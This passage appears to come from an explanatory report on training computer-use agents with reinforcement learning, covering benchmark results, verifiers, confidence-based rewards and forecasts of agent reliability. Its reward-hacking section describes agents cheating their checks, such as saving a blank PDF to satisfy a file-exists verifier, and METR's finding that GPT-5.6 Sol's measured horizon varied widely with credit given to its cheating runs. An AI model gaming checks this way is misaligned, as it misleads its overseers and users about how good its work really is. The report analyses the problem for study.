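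| Qwen3-VL-8B, starting model | 40.5% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | 48.2% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ComputerSD | 47.5% | 27.5% | 24.5% |
| EvoCUA-8B, starting model | 47.3% | 31.6% | 24.4% |
| EvoCUA-8B, GRPO | 52.2% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B, ComputerSD | 55.7% | 35.4% | 27.8% |

GRPO raised Qwen's score by 7.7 points on the trained categories and lowered it by 1.4 points on the held-out ones. The drop is only about two of the 139 held-out tasks, so it is weak evidence that GRPO does harm. The evidence that GRPO brought no gain on held-out tasks is stronger, because the second model did not improve on them either. Even the 7.7-point gain may be inflated, since the agents appear to have practised on the same 222 tasks used to measure it.

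GRPO did raise Qwen's score on Windows by 4.1 points, so what an agent learns isn't always tied to one system. ComputerSD improved both models on all three tests, but part of its advantage may come from outside the training. The second model learned to judge steps from notes written by Kimi K3, a much stronger model, and may have gained knowledge from them that GRPO alone could not supply. That would fit Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model can extend a weaker one's abilities.

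An alternative is to let the agent practise on the new software. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) takes this approach with phone applications and cites earlier evidence that practising on a new application can improve an agent's results on it. For the clerk, this would mean giving the agent a safe copy of the supplier's website to practise on.

### Rewards for cheating

A verifier can only reward what it checks. If it checks only that a PDF with the right name exists, an agent can earn the reward by saving a blank page, and training will encourage that shortcut. This is called reward hacking, and it can make an agent look more dependable while its work gets worse.

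METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly cheating can distort a measurement. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, with the estimate rising as it gave more credit to runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress, so a small change in the counting rule could place Sol behind earlier models or far ahead of later ones.

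The three figures describe how Sol behaved, but they can't establish that reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They do show why a rising success rate doesn't by itself prove that training has worked. A model that can reason about its task can also reason about the check that grades its work, and becoming more capable may make it better at finding gaps in that check.

Developers can close a gap once they know about it, for example by checking what the PDF contains. They can also grade the agent's work on a separate machine, as Terminal-Bench 3.0 does. Neither measure catches a shortcut that nobody has thought of. An agent that passes every check in training could still cheat in ordinary use, where the checks are usually weaker.

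### Work that software can't check

Some work has no reliable check. A program can compare an invoice total with a bank record, but it can't easily decide whether a letter to an angry customer is tactful or whether a research question is worth asking. Models did worse on such open-ended work in METR's November tests.

People could grade an agent's practice attempts, but training involves a lot of them. OpenWebRL's small agent made about 54,000. At five minutes each, grading them would take one person 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

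Using a stronger model to judge an agent's actions is cheaper. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score proposed actions from 0 to 10 during training, but its scores did not provide consistently good guidance, particularly on the more realistic tasks with software tools. Judging single steps may be harder than judging finished work, because a step that looks useless can turn out to be necessary.

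Reinforcement learning is also hard to apply to finished work that has no clear answer. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues never recommended acceptance, so training on a simple pass or fail from them would have taught the agents nothing. Agents could learn from detailed scores, but they might learn to produce whatever the reviewer scores highly. Progress on such work will probably lag behind progress on work with a clear answer, because training depends on a judge that can recognise each improvement.

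### Training agents to admit doubt

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives an agent no reason to admit doubt. If it stops and says it isn't sure, it gets 0, the same as for a confident mistake, whereas a guess might earn 1.

Developers could reward accurate confidence as well. Suppose the agent states a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its result, and the reward is

s − (q − s)²

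where s is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent's real chance of success is p, its average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time loses 0.40 on average if it always claims certainty, but only 0.24 if it claims 60%. It loses still less, 0.15, if half its tasks have a 90% chance of success and half a 30% chance, and it can tell which are which. The clerk would then know which invoices to check by hand.

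Rewards for asking questions work in a similar way. If a question takes away 0.1 of the agent's reward but raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%, asking increases the expected reward. If it raises the chance only from 95% to 97%, asking lowers the expected reward. Training an agent to make this choice requires practice tasks with missing information and a person, or a model playing the user, to answer its questions. If every practice request is complete, a question only uses up a turn, and training may teach the agent not to ask.

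The evidence from 2026 is clearer about the need for such training than about its effects. The Princeton team and Mehta both found that agents' stated confidence poorly predicted their results, but neither tested training that rewards accurate confidence. Too few tasks in OSWorld 2.0 require the agent to ask a question for the benchmark to measure whether a trained agent has learned when to ask.

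### How soon will agents be dependable?

People who extrapolate from recent trends expect rapid progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if the trend continues, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

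Others expect the last part to take much longer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level ability, is about a decade away. In September 2026, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra had already reached AGI. Even if all three are right, the clerk could still get a dependable agent for invoices, which is a much smaller achievement than AGI.

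The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI will succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours, a question closer to office work. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction.

The trend on METR's tasks points to an earlier date. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours in May 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best models will reach eight hours before the end of 2026. OpenAI's internal research tasks suggest a later date. Agents' success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, they will reach 80% around September 2027. Two measurements are a poor basis for a forecast, and agents usually master the easiest tasks first, so the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 seems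 reasonable for ordinary work and the experts' forecast of 2030 seems rather late.

The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Later evidence has also weakened some technical doubts. Agents now complete many checkable tasks that take a person days, and the limit that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics hasn't held in the tests of agents that take many turns. There is much less evidence against the doubts about unfamiliar software, unchecked work and agents that don't know when they are wrong.
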